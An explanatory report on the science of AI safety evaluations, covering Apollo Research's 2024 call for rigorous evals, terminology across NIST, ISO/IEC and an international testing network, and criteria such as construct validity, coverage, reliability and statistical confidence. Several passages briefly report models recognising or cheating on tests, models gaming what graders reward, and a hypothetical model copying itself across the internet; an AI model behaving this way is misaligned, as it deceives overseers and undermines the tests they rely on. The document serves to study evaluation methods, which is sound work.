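# Shared terminology, standards and quality criteria for AI safety evaluations

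## What did Apollo Research argue in "We need a Science of Evals"?

An evaluation of an AI model, or "eval", is a set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the model's answers. Some are multiple-choice exams. In others, the model works for hours with a computer and a set of tools, and testers check whether it completed the task. Developers, governments and independent testing firms use the results to judge how useful a model is and how dangerous it might be. Like any field of measurement, AI evaluation needs agreed terms, a way to tell good tests from bad ones, and procedures that different testers can share, but in early 2024 it had little of this.

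A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding a security hole in a piece of software. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways, such as whether it reports its own mistake or hides it. The two can differ, since a model may be quite capable of writing a convincing lie but almost never do so. Capability tests can miss an ability that a model has, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools, settings or training so that the ability shows.

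Since 2023 several AI companies have published safety policies, often called "responsible scaling policies", in which they commit to stronger safeguards, or to holding a model back, once tests show that it has reached some dangerous level of ability. If the threshold is helping a novice make a biological weapon, a test that understates the model's ability could lead the company to release it without the promised safeguards, while a test that overstates that ability could delay the release unnecessarily.

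*We Need A 'Science of Evals'*, a blog post published on 22 January 2024 by Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI models for deception, starts by arguing that company policies already depended on evals and that future laws might tie risk thresholds to specific ones. A company that would lose a lot of money by not releasing a model may then challenge the decision in court, and Apollo did not think the evals of the time would withstand that scrutiny.

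### The evidence of January 2024

Apollo's main example was that changes to a prompt can alter a model's score even when they are unrelated to the ability being tested. Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023 that subtle formatting changes could move the accuracy of several widely used open-source models by up to 76 percentage points in tests where the prompt includes a few worked examples. Anthropic had reported that accuracy shifted by about 5 points after changes as small as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), or adding a space before the answer. Bsharat and colleagues had found that models did better when the prompt offered them a $300,000 tip.

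Scores also kept rising as people found better ways to prompt models. Apollo Research's example was Google's newly announced Gemini Ultra, which had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 and set a record on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Gemini set the record with a new prompting technique called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. When each model instead reasoned through every question 32 times and gave its most frequent answer, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft used another technique, Medprompt, to push GPT-4 slightly past Gemini's record. The ranking of the two models therefore depended on the prompting technique. This is a bigger problem for safety evaluations, where the important result is often that a model cannot do something, because a better technique may soon show that it can.

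These findings describe the models of 2022 and 2023, and the figures do not carry over to those of 2026. When Apollo Research cross-posted the piece to LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter pointed out that a moderate amount of extra training on similar questions would probably have removed most of the sensitivity to prompts. Apollo answered that outsiders can often prompt a model but not retrain it, so it matters how far prompting alone can get. It added that the field had no rule for how much difference such training makes, and that it would like one. Work of this kind has since begun. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, from July 2025, under the heading *Science of Evaluations*.

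### From a nascent field to one "ready for law"

Apollo Research noted that even shoes are tested by repeated bending before they are sold, and that aircraft materials undergo far harsher tests for fatigue, flexibility, temperature and humidity. It wanted AI evaluation to reach a similar state and described three stages for getting there, pairing each with a period of aviation history.

A nascent field has few agreed practices, and researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures. Aviation was at this stage at the beginning of the 20th century, when pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly at all. In the maturation phase, companies, academics, auditors and policymakers informally agree on norms, but these are not yet firm enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo dated this phase in aviation to roughly 1920 to 1950, and cited the US Air Commerce Act of 1926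 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944. A mature field has formal standards, statistical confidence estimates and agreed consequences for any given result, and is "ready for law", as aviation was after about 1960.

The dates are roughly right, though 1944 needs explaining. States signed the treaty that provides for ICAO in Chicago in December 1944, a provisional body operated from 1945, and ICAO itself began work in April 1947, when the treaty came into force. The Air Commerce Act fits the scheme less well. It was a binding federal statute under which the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft, and it came near the start of the phase in which, on Apollo's account, norms are still informal. Aviation had law before it had a mature science of testing, and one effect of the law was that officials began working on the technical rules. Apollo's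 qualifier "comprehensive" allows for this, but the history gives little support to the idea that law has to come last.

Apollo did not place all of AI evaluation at the bottom of the ladder. Researchers on fairness and bias had years of practice behind them, along with voluntary standards such as model cards (short documents that describe a model's intended uses and test results). The youngest part was testing language models for dangerous capabilities, which was also the part on which safety policies leaned. A mature version of it, in Apollo's view, should be able to answer six questions:

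- What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? A test with a single prompt and no paraphrases covers almost nothing.
- How well do the results hold up under different conditions and in other contexts?
- Do reruns consistently give the same result?
- Does the evaluation support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
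- How accurately do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

Some of this is hard to do. To claim with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a single failure. The trials also have to resemble normal use, which is again a question of coverage.

For researchers, Apollo Research reduced the list to two problems: whether an evaluation measures the right quantity, and how far anyone can trust the result. A test for violent language built from the most glaring examples, for instance, may miss subtler forms. Apollo therefore suggested that evaluators search for edge cases that challenge their own definitions, perhaps with automated help, and decide whether they want to measure a model's average behaviour or its worst. To make results more trustworthy, it asked for ways to detect leaks from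 the test data, systematic comparisons of prompting with retraining, and proper hypothesis tests, which might show that a model is above a threshold with a p-value below 0.00001. It pointed to existing work of this kind, such as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that the apparently sudden "emergence" of new abilities in larger models depended mainly on the choice of metric.

Apollo also suggested using the amount of computation needed to draw a given behaviour out of a model as a unit of measurement. According to a follow-up comment on LessWrong, testers could compare all the known methods of provoking bad behaviour, pick the most efficient, and report how many operations of attack by that method a model withstood. The comment acknowledged that an undiscovered method might always be more efficient, so the number would rank models by robustness but guarantee nothing about them.

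Apollo described the post as a call for action and "not a solution outline". It wanted public funders, including the US National Science Foundation and the standards agency NIST, to give grants for research on evaluation methods, and large AI companies to pay too, since they profit from better methods. It also wanted lawmakers and researchers to start talking early. It suggested that academics and companies define basic terms together, for example in workshops, "so that we at least talk and write in compatible language".

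### Objections on the forum

One commenter replaced the word "eval" with "experiment" throughout the post and found that "eval" had been covering many different things. The commenter doubted that there could be a science of propensity tests in general, because the category is so broad. Capability tests at least divide into recognisable kinds: tests of what a scheming model could do if it wanted to, what users can get out of a model with today's tools, and what they might get out of it in a few years if the developer released it openly. Apollo Research partly agreed and said that working through such subcategories was necessary, but it kept the broad title because they all need some reason for confidence in their results. The doubt about propensity tests has held up fairly well. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, was working on the subject at the time and later released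 *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* as an unfinished draft with which it was "not especially satisfied".

Another commenter criticized the aviation comparison. Aircraft testers want to know whether a plane can safely fly a certain distance, which is a lower bound on what it can do. They don't need to find the distance it could never exceed. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want that kind of upper bound, which is much harder to establish. One successful setup is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't means ruling out success in every setup anyone might devise.

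A commenter who writes as L Rudolf L concluded from this that evaluators should stop trying to establish upper bounds on what models can do and get very good at finding frightening demonstrations quickly. The commenter argued that a model visibly copying itself across the internet would persuade policymakers without a proof of what models can never do. Apollo Research replied that it valued demonstrations just as highly, but that people will treat a failure to find anything as evidence of safety whether or not the testers intend it, especially when a release depends on the result. I think Apollo is right about how companies and governments use test results, and that this is a good reason to work on upper bounds.

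Apollo Research said it was unsure whether positive guarantees of safety were possible. In comments sent to NIST soon afterwards, it conceded that a tester who finds nothing cannot easily tell a harmless model from a flawed experiment. The funder Open Philanthropy later asked for tests that can rule serious risks in as well as out, which is close to L Rudolf L's position.

L Rudolf L also argued that planes are safe because engineers know the conditions in which they will fly, design for those, and keep them out of others. Similarly, developers who cannot show that a model behaves well in some situation can keep it out of that situation. Apollo Research called the comparison a straw man and offered its own version of an upper bound, that within a given temperature range the wing material breaks on average once in 10 million flight miles. But that bound already includes operating limits, so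 the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Both accepted that planes and language models differ in the number of conditions that matter. A few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what a plane meets, but no such short list exists for a model that answers millions of strangers.

The same commenter worried that readers would come away wanting standardised numbers to show to "serious people", when the main problem was that nobody could predict much about AI models. The commenter argued that science advances by prediction and that standards must wait for its findings. Apollo replied that better predictions were the aim, and that the post would be "net negative" if standardised numbers were its main takeaway. Apollo Research's later *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* shows mixed progress. In it, Marius Hobbhahn named a paper by Ruan and colleagues as the most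 exciting "science of evals" paper to date. The paper used patterns in benchmark scores to predict how larger models in the same family would perform. The forum copy of the reading list adds that Apollo checked new methods for estimating a model's chance of success at agent tasks and found them poorly calibrated.

One commenter objected that a field can look mature and still be missing something basic, alluding to Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who described science as long settled periods broken by upheavals. The objection got no reply. This is a hazard for a field meant to become "ready for law", since a statute is harder to revise than a research programme.

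### The complaint about reinventing the wheel

Researchers with a longer history in AI evaluation raised a different objection. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, applauded Apollo's initiative and supported its overall message, but added comments "on culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". This criticism is only partly fair, since Apollo had credited both benchmark builders and fairness researchers. Still, psychologists have discussed Apollo's question about what an evaluation precisely measures since the 1950s. They call it construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. The post does not use the term, though Apollo did use it in its comments to NIST.

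In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Cambridge researcher John Burden treated "Evals" as one emerging area within a wider discipline, alongside approaches that borrow from the study of cognition. He shared Apollo's goal of a rigorous science that helps to make AI safe. Seven months later, *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) described research communities that had developed in isolation, used conflicting terminologies and overlooked each other's work. If this is right, safety evaluators and AI companies could agree on every basic term at a workshop and still lack a shared vocabulary with the rest of the field.

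### What Apollo told NIST

When NIST asked for public comments on its duties under the October 2023 US executive order on AI, Apollo Research submitted definitions. It defined evaluation as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems" and counted red-teaming and benchmarking as types of evaluation. Red-teamers search for a capability and can show that it exists, but they don't estimate how often it would appear in ordinary use. Benchmarking, in Apollo's sense, estimates how likely a behaviour is over a certain range of inputs. Other evaluators define these terms differently. Apollo noted that few authoritative definitions existed and asked NIST to write standard ones.

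Apollo's case for standards was partly commercial. It argued that clear rules help small firms compete, make investment less risky and spare companies the cost of rebuilding products when regulation arrives. Shared international standards would also let a developer do its safety checks once and have them count in many markets, whereas a company that followed voluntary guidance in early 2024 got little in return. Apollo proposed starting with voluntary standards and reviewing them, perhaps every year, as the science developed. It wanted them to cover evaluators as well as evaluations, and warned that without independent guidance the standards could end up too low. Apollo carries out evaluations, so it stood to gain from such rules, though they would bind it too.

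Two of its other requests went beyond the blog post. One was for minimum reporting requirements, modelled on guidelines in medical research, so that outsiders could compare results. The other was for a government agency to collect data on accidents and near misses after release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and use them to check whether evaluations had detected the problems they should have. It also returned to aviation, this time to warn that decades of formal standards had not removed the need for independent testers. Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had found that the manufacturer in effect controlled much of the safety assurance.

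Apollo Research has since put more weight on the limits of testing. Its *Our Current Policy Positions* builds on the 2024 post by claiming that evaluations alone cannot assure the safety of an AI system and must be combined with other layers of defence. Apollo still compares evaluations with other fields in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), where it hopes for an evaluation ecosystem modelled on larger, established industries.

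In July 2026, a paper featured in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* returned to the question of measuring the right quantity. Visible misbehaviour was falling in the most advanced models, and the researchers asked whether the models were becoming better aligned or only better at doing what they believe their graders reward. They found that the reinforcement learning used on production models increases such reward-seeking, so the fall in misbehaviour may partly reflect the models' guesses about the grader. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that some recent incidents had arisen well before the models were finished, so testing the final version could not have caught them. It now wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies during development, with the same access as employees.

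## Do evaluators now use the same words in the same way?

In 2024 Apollo Research wanted academics and companies to define their basic terms together. Since then NIST, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and a network of governments have all published definitions. These definitions still differ, but most of the differences are easy to translate once a reader knows about them. A few can mislead because evaluators use one word for two quantities, and a reader can't tell which one was measured.

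### One model, four scores

Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of solving each item in a test, and that its attempts are independent of one another. If the testers allow five attempts per item, they can score the model in several ways:

| An item counts as solved if | Calculation | Score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single attempt succeeds | 0.6 | 60% | How often does one try work? |
| at least one of five succeeds | 1 − 0.4⁵ | about 99% | Can the model do this within a few tries? |
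| at least three of five succeed | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ | about 68% | Are most of its tries right? |
| all five succeed | 0.6⁵ | about 8% | Does it work every time? |

Any of these could appear in a report as the model's "success rate". Someone worried about misuse should look at the 99%, since an attacker can keep trying, while a company that wants to leave its payroll to the model should look at the 8%. Evaluators call the second rule "pass@5", or "pass@k" for any number of attempts. In July 2026 *Best Practice*, a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warned that the choice between such rules affects what a test measures. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union.

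The scores differ this much only because the failures in the example are random. If the model always solved the same 60% of items and never solved the rest, all four rules would give 60%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy figures don't distinguish these two cases, and that the difference matters because a company can work around failures only if it knows where they will occur. It recommends that NIST treat reliability as a separate goal of evaluation, alongside capability. In the researchers' tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability barely improved. Those models are now old, but the distinction between capability and reliability still applies.

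"Accuracy" can also mean either a model's score on a particular set of questions or its expected score on all questions of the same kind. NIST calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in its report AI 800-3. If a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, and gives the same answers whenever the testers rerun the exam, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain because the 100 questions are only a sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%.

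### Evaluation, benchmark and elicitation

In its glossary, the Network defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers present to a model, and a "testing run" as a collection of such sets. It acknowledges in a footnote that others often call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation". A model that "passed the evaluation" could therefore have passed one multiple-choice exam or a programme of many tests. In 2024, Apollo used a third definition, which treated benchmarking as one type of evaluation, alongside red-teaming. These differences give some support to the complaint on LessWrong that "eval" covers too many things. This ambiguity would matter most in a law that required "an evaluation" before release without saying how much testing that meant.

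The word "elicitation" causes more trouble. The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" and notes that NIST calls the same process "performance optimisation". The first name suggests bringing out an ability the model already has, while the second suggests preparing the model for the test. Such preparation can go too far if testers tune their prompts too closely to the test questions, because the model will then score higher than it could on new ones.

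The Network adds that elicitation does not always mean looking for the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers may only want to bring the model to the level that matters for their purpose, which could be its typical performance in ordinary use. This is reasonable for a business choosing a customer-service chatbot, but tests for the dangerous abilities that worried Apollo need to look for the upper limit. Under the Network's definition, a developer could truthfully report capability elicitation after only prompting the model as an ordinary customer would. Anyone reading such a report for safety purposes needs to know what level the testers were aiming for and how hard they tried to reach it.

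A "fair" comparison between models can also mean either giving every model the same prompt or giving each model the prompt that suits it best. The Network wants testers to score all answers by the same criteria, but to choose prompts according to what they are trying to learn. The dispute over whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 led on MMLU was partly about how to prompt the models.

Some words have moved into AI evaluation from safety engineering. According to researchers at Princeton University, NIST's draft glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", a wording adapted from an ISO/IEC document. The researchers build on this definition but make robustness one of four parts of reliability, together with consistency, predictability and safety. By "safety" they mean how often an AI agent breaks set rules and how much harm its failures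 do. Most people in AI safety would find it strange to treat safety as a part of reliability, since they would either treat reliability as a part of safety or not mention it.

### Testing, verification and validation

ISO and IEC took their vocabulary from software engineering. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), a final draft that national bodies voted on in summer 2025, explains how existing standards for software testing and document review apply to AI. Testing in this sense includes checks on data quality and static testing, in which people or tools examine a system without running it. Someone who only reads an AI system's documentation could therefore be doing part of the work the draft covers. In the Network's guide, by contrast, every evaluation involves giving a model tasks.

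Engineers usually distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A bridge can meet its specification and still fail validation if it is in the wrong place. The distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because nobody has written a complete specification of what it should do.

ISO/IEC and NIST also group the terms differently. ISO/IEC uses "Testing of AI" as the title of a whole series, in which *Verification and validation analysis* (2025) and the guidance on red teaming are separate parts. NIST lists testing as one of four terms in "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV).

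"Validation" also has other meanings. Machine-learning researchers use "validation set" for data on which they adjust a model before the final test. The Network avoids this clash by calling the equivalent data in an elicitation experiment a "tuning set". But it also tells testers to "validate" automated graders by comparing their marks with human judgements, and lists "validation steps" for checking that a benchmark suits its purpose. In those cases testers are validating the test, whereas in TEVV they are validating the AI system.

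In its July 2025 *Outline* for a standard on TEVV, NIST asked reviewers whether its map of the concepts was consistent and how its approach would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance. It told subscribers that it saw the planned document as its framework around current and future ISO/IEC standards, which implies that it did not mean to compete with them. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for building customised assessments, and the first thing it asked for comments on was the definition and use of those same four terms. NIST routinely asks for comments on drafts and may have had its own definitions, but it still considered them open to change more than two years after Apollo had asked it to write standard ones.

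### Attempts at a common language

NIST's most direct attempt so far at a shared vocabulary came in January 2026 from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft guide with a glossary. CAISI asked which other common terms it should define and which ones the field should standardise. The Network then based its own guide on the draft but chose different words for some of the same things. It recorded the differences, so readers can translate between the two vocabularies.

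Other glossaries have narrower aims. NIST (2025) attached one to a report on ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and limited the definitions to that document. It defines an "application" as a system based on generative AI that NIST can reach through a software interface for testing, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. The AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* draws on definitions from NIST and from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks. The Alliance acknowledges that it mixes standard terms with others it finds useful. Such glossaries help people read a particular document but do little to make terminology consistent across documents.

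Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, tried a different approach. They studied the design of many existing evaluations and described their parts in words that researchers already used. The framework has seven main elements:

- the target, meaning the capability under test and the purpose of testing it
- the task
- the subject, usually an AI system, with its version and settings
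- the inputs, including the test data and prompting techniques
- the judging of the outputs
- the measurement, including metrics and baselines
- the analysis of the results

Two of their distinctions are particularly useful. They separate the criterion, the quality that evaluators care about, from the metric, the formula they use to measure it. If the criterion is translation quality, the number of edits needed to correct a translation is a metric, and people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. They also separate annotators, who label the correct answers before the test, from evaluators, who judge the model's answers afterwards. Other researchers often call both groups annotators.

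Even this careful scheme differs from official usage. For Carro and colleagues, an "evaluator" can be an AI model that grades a poem. In the Network's guide, that model is a "judge" or "autograder", and an evaluator is a person or organisation that conducts the tests. Carro and colleagues wanted to describe existing language without imposing a new one, so their framework is easy to adopt but can't settle which usage should become standard. They applied it to three papers as a demonstration. It may be most useful as a checklist for finding what a report has left out, whatever terms the report uses.

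Security researchers have gone further towards a common vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with the aim of "establishing a common language". It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The taxonomy should help red-teamers describe what they tried, but it uses "capabilities" to mean what the attacker can do, not what the model can do.

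### Ethics and safety researchers ask the same question

Different vocabularies can hide agreement as well as disagreement. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two fields that often compete for attention and money. The most common theme was that safety claims need better evidence, which appeared in 74.65% of the ethics papers and 76.09% of the safety papers in that part of the analysis.

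These percentages cover only 163 of the 3,555 papers, 71 from ethics and 92 from safety. They represent 53 ethics papers and 70 safety papers, together about 3.5% of the whole collection. The researchers used an AI model to select papers that engaged seriously with the other field or combined the concerns of both, and checked a sample of its decisions themselves. The selected papers may be more likely than most to question their own field's methods. A second AI model identified the themes, and the researchers did not compare its coding with an independent human judgement.

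Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety have raised problems of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues complained that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they claim to measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes, tools for reading a model's internal state, might be detecting whether a sentence contained a negation instead of whether it was true. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields' largest opportunity to work together is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. At present the fields mostly work separately, since 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

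### From "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis Dickey published the next day, the change covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but not statutes. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the laws that use the term "AI".

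For now, the new term "super intelligence" has the same definition as artificial intelligence in federal law, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. An email spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence. AI companies and researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in almost every field.

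The effect on NIST was quick but uneven. NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September 2026, one day after the order, but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* uses the phrase "SI measurement and evaluation" directly after mentioning the "US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The November taxonomy is a "NIST SI Report" on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", and NIST pages from that month call CAISI "CAISSI". A researcher who searches only for "AI" could now miss some of the agency's newest work.

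Other departments have had similar trouble. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported for Newsweek on 6 December that officials had mostly complied but that both terms appeared on leading agencies' websites. The State Department described one initiative as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the page. An Energy Department announcement used "AI" in its descriptions of six of the 12 science projects. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for the most advanced language models, which would give the abbreviation a second official meaning.

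The order does not bind ISO/IEC, the European Union or the other members of the Network, and it does not change the meanings of "evaluation", "elicitation" and "validation". For international work, it mainly adds a translation step. NIST wants its TEVV standard to fit with ISO/IEC documents that use "AI", so either the drafters will have to switch terms or readers will have to know that the two terms mean the same thing. The risk of misunderstanding is greater when people discuss how dangerous a system is. A federal report on "SI evaluation" may concern ordinary software, but a reader abroad could easily think it describes a test of whether a machine has surpassed human beings.

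## How can one tell whether an evaluation is good?

Most of the criteria evaluators use to judge a test appear in some form among the six questions in Apollo's 2024 post. Two large reviews of published benchmarks have found that designers often neglect these criteria. Work in 2025 and 2026 has also shown that models can recognise a test or cheat on it, a problem Apollo's post did not discuss in detail.

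### Construct validity

An evaluation's construct validity depends on what people claim it measures as well as on the test itself. GSM8K, for example, is a popular set of school maths problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge it a generally valid test of school maths, but are more cautious about its use as a test of logical reasoning. A model that gets a problem wrong may have reasoned badly, but it may also have misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. GSM8K's designers knew this and gave their own model a calculator.

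Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Another problem was that 12.3% took their questions only from data that was easy to get, which can distort results. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on those questions may not show how well it handles harder arithmetic.

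The percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that companies rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that one way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. Scores on one test of mathematical reasoning should correlate closely with scores on other tests of it, and less closely with scores on tests of different abilities. A safety test fails this check if its scores simply follow general ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing benchmarks may have this problem. If they do, a better score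 is poor evidence that a model is safer.

### Coverage

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the kinds of risk it tests for, how it turns results into an estimate of risk, and how its scores relate to real-world harm.

| Feature of the benchmark | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
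| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Lists its own blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Justifies those levels | 14 | 7% |

Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 test for new forms of familiar risks, such as new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Five cover problems that researchers understand but rarely treat as safety risks, and two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A fixed set of questions will naturally cover risks its designers already had in mind, so the 81% figure is more a criticism of the collection than of each benchmark in it. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as indicative.

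They also propose weighting failures by how common each kind of request is:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and take the shares from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Recalculated per million requests, the results are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Requests not refused, per million |
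|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 11,500 |

The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, which makes violence look ten times as common a problem as sexual content. An appendix lists them correctly, and its figures follow from the formula.

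The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 1,000. Higher exposure does not necessarily mean greater harm, since one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many sexual stories. The formula also assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse the benchmark's prompts.

### Robustness and reproducibility

A robust result stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Princeton's comment to NIST, tested this. The conference version scores 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on twelve reliability metrics. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also paraphrased the instructions, changed data formats and injected software faults with a probability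 of 20%.

Most models handled the faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the task. Consistency was also low. The researchers score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a model solves a task, and average this over all tasks. A model that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, gets 1 for that task. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

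Reliability again improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. The study used only these two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each.

The study also showed how much a faulty answer key can affect results. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton researchers used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on these tasks, and the models appeared better at judging their own chances of success. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident if its answer is wrongly marked as incorrect.

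An evaluation is reproducible if other people get the same result when they repeat it from its description. A model label such as "GPT-4" is too vague for this. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the access date, inference settings, system prompt, scoring rubric and the version of any AI judge. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning the same analysis on the same data, analysing those data differently, and repeating the study with new data. In the social and behavioural sciences, success in one of these barely predicts success in the others. Rerunning the published code and getting the published score therefore checks only a small part of the claim.

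### Statistical confidence

A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%. If the questions are a random sample of those that matter, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

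This interval is for generalized accuracy, since benchmark accuracy concerns only these 200 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-3, estimates generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In such a model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Treating the difficulties as random draws from a larger population lets the analyst estimate how much the score would vary with a different set of questions.

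Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averaging, but had narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A developer could then truthfully claim a lead on the benchmark without good evidence of a lead on similar questions.

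The mixed models also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models tested, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%. The mixed models showed that results on any one question were more consistent in word problems about tables than in formal logic, which the average score does not show. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data that analysts can only partly check.

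Safety testers often care about failures that are far too rare to appear in 200 questions. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5% after 29,956 trials, so a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

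The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A tester may write 300 scenarios and have a model produce 100 paraphrases of each. If the paraphrases of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has 300 trials, and can only conclude that failures are rarer than about 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the model behaves in the test as it would outside it, and that the grader catches every failure. A grader that misses half of them doubles the number of trials needed.

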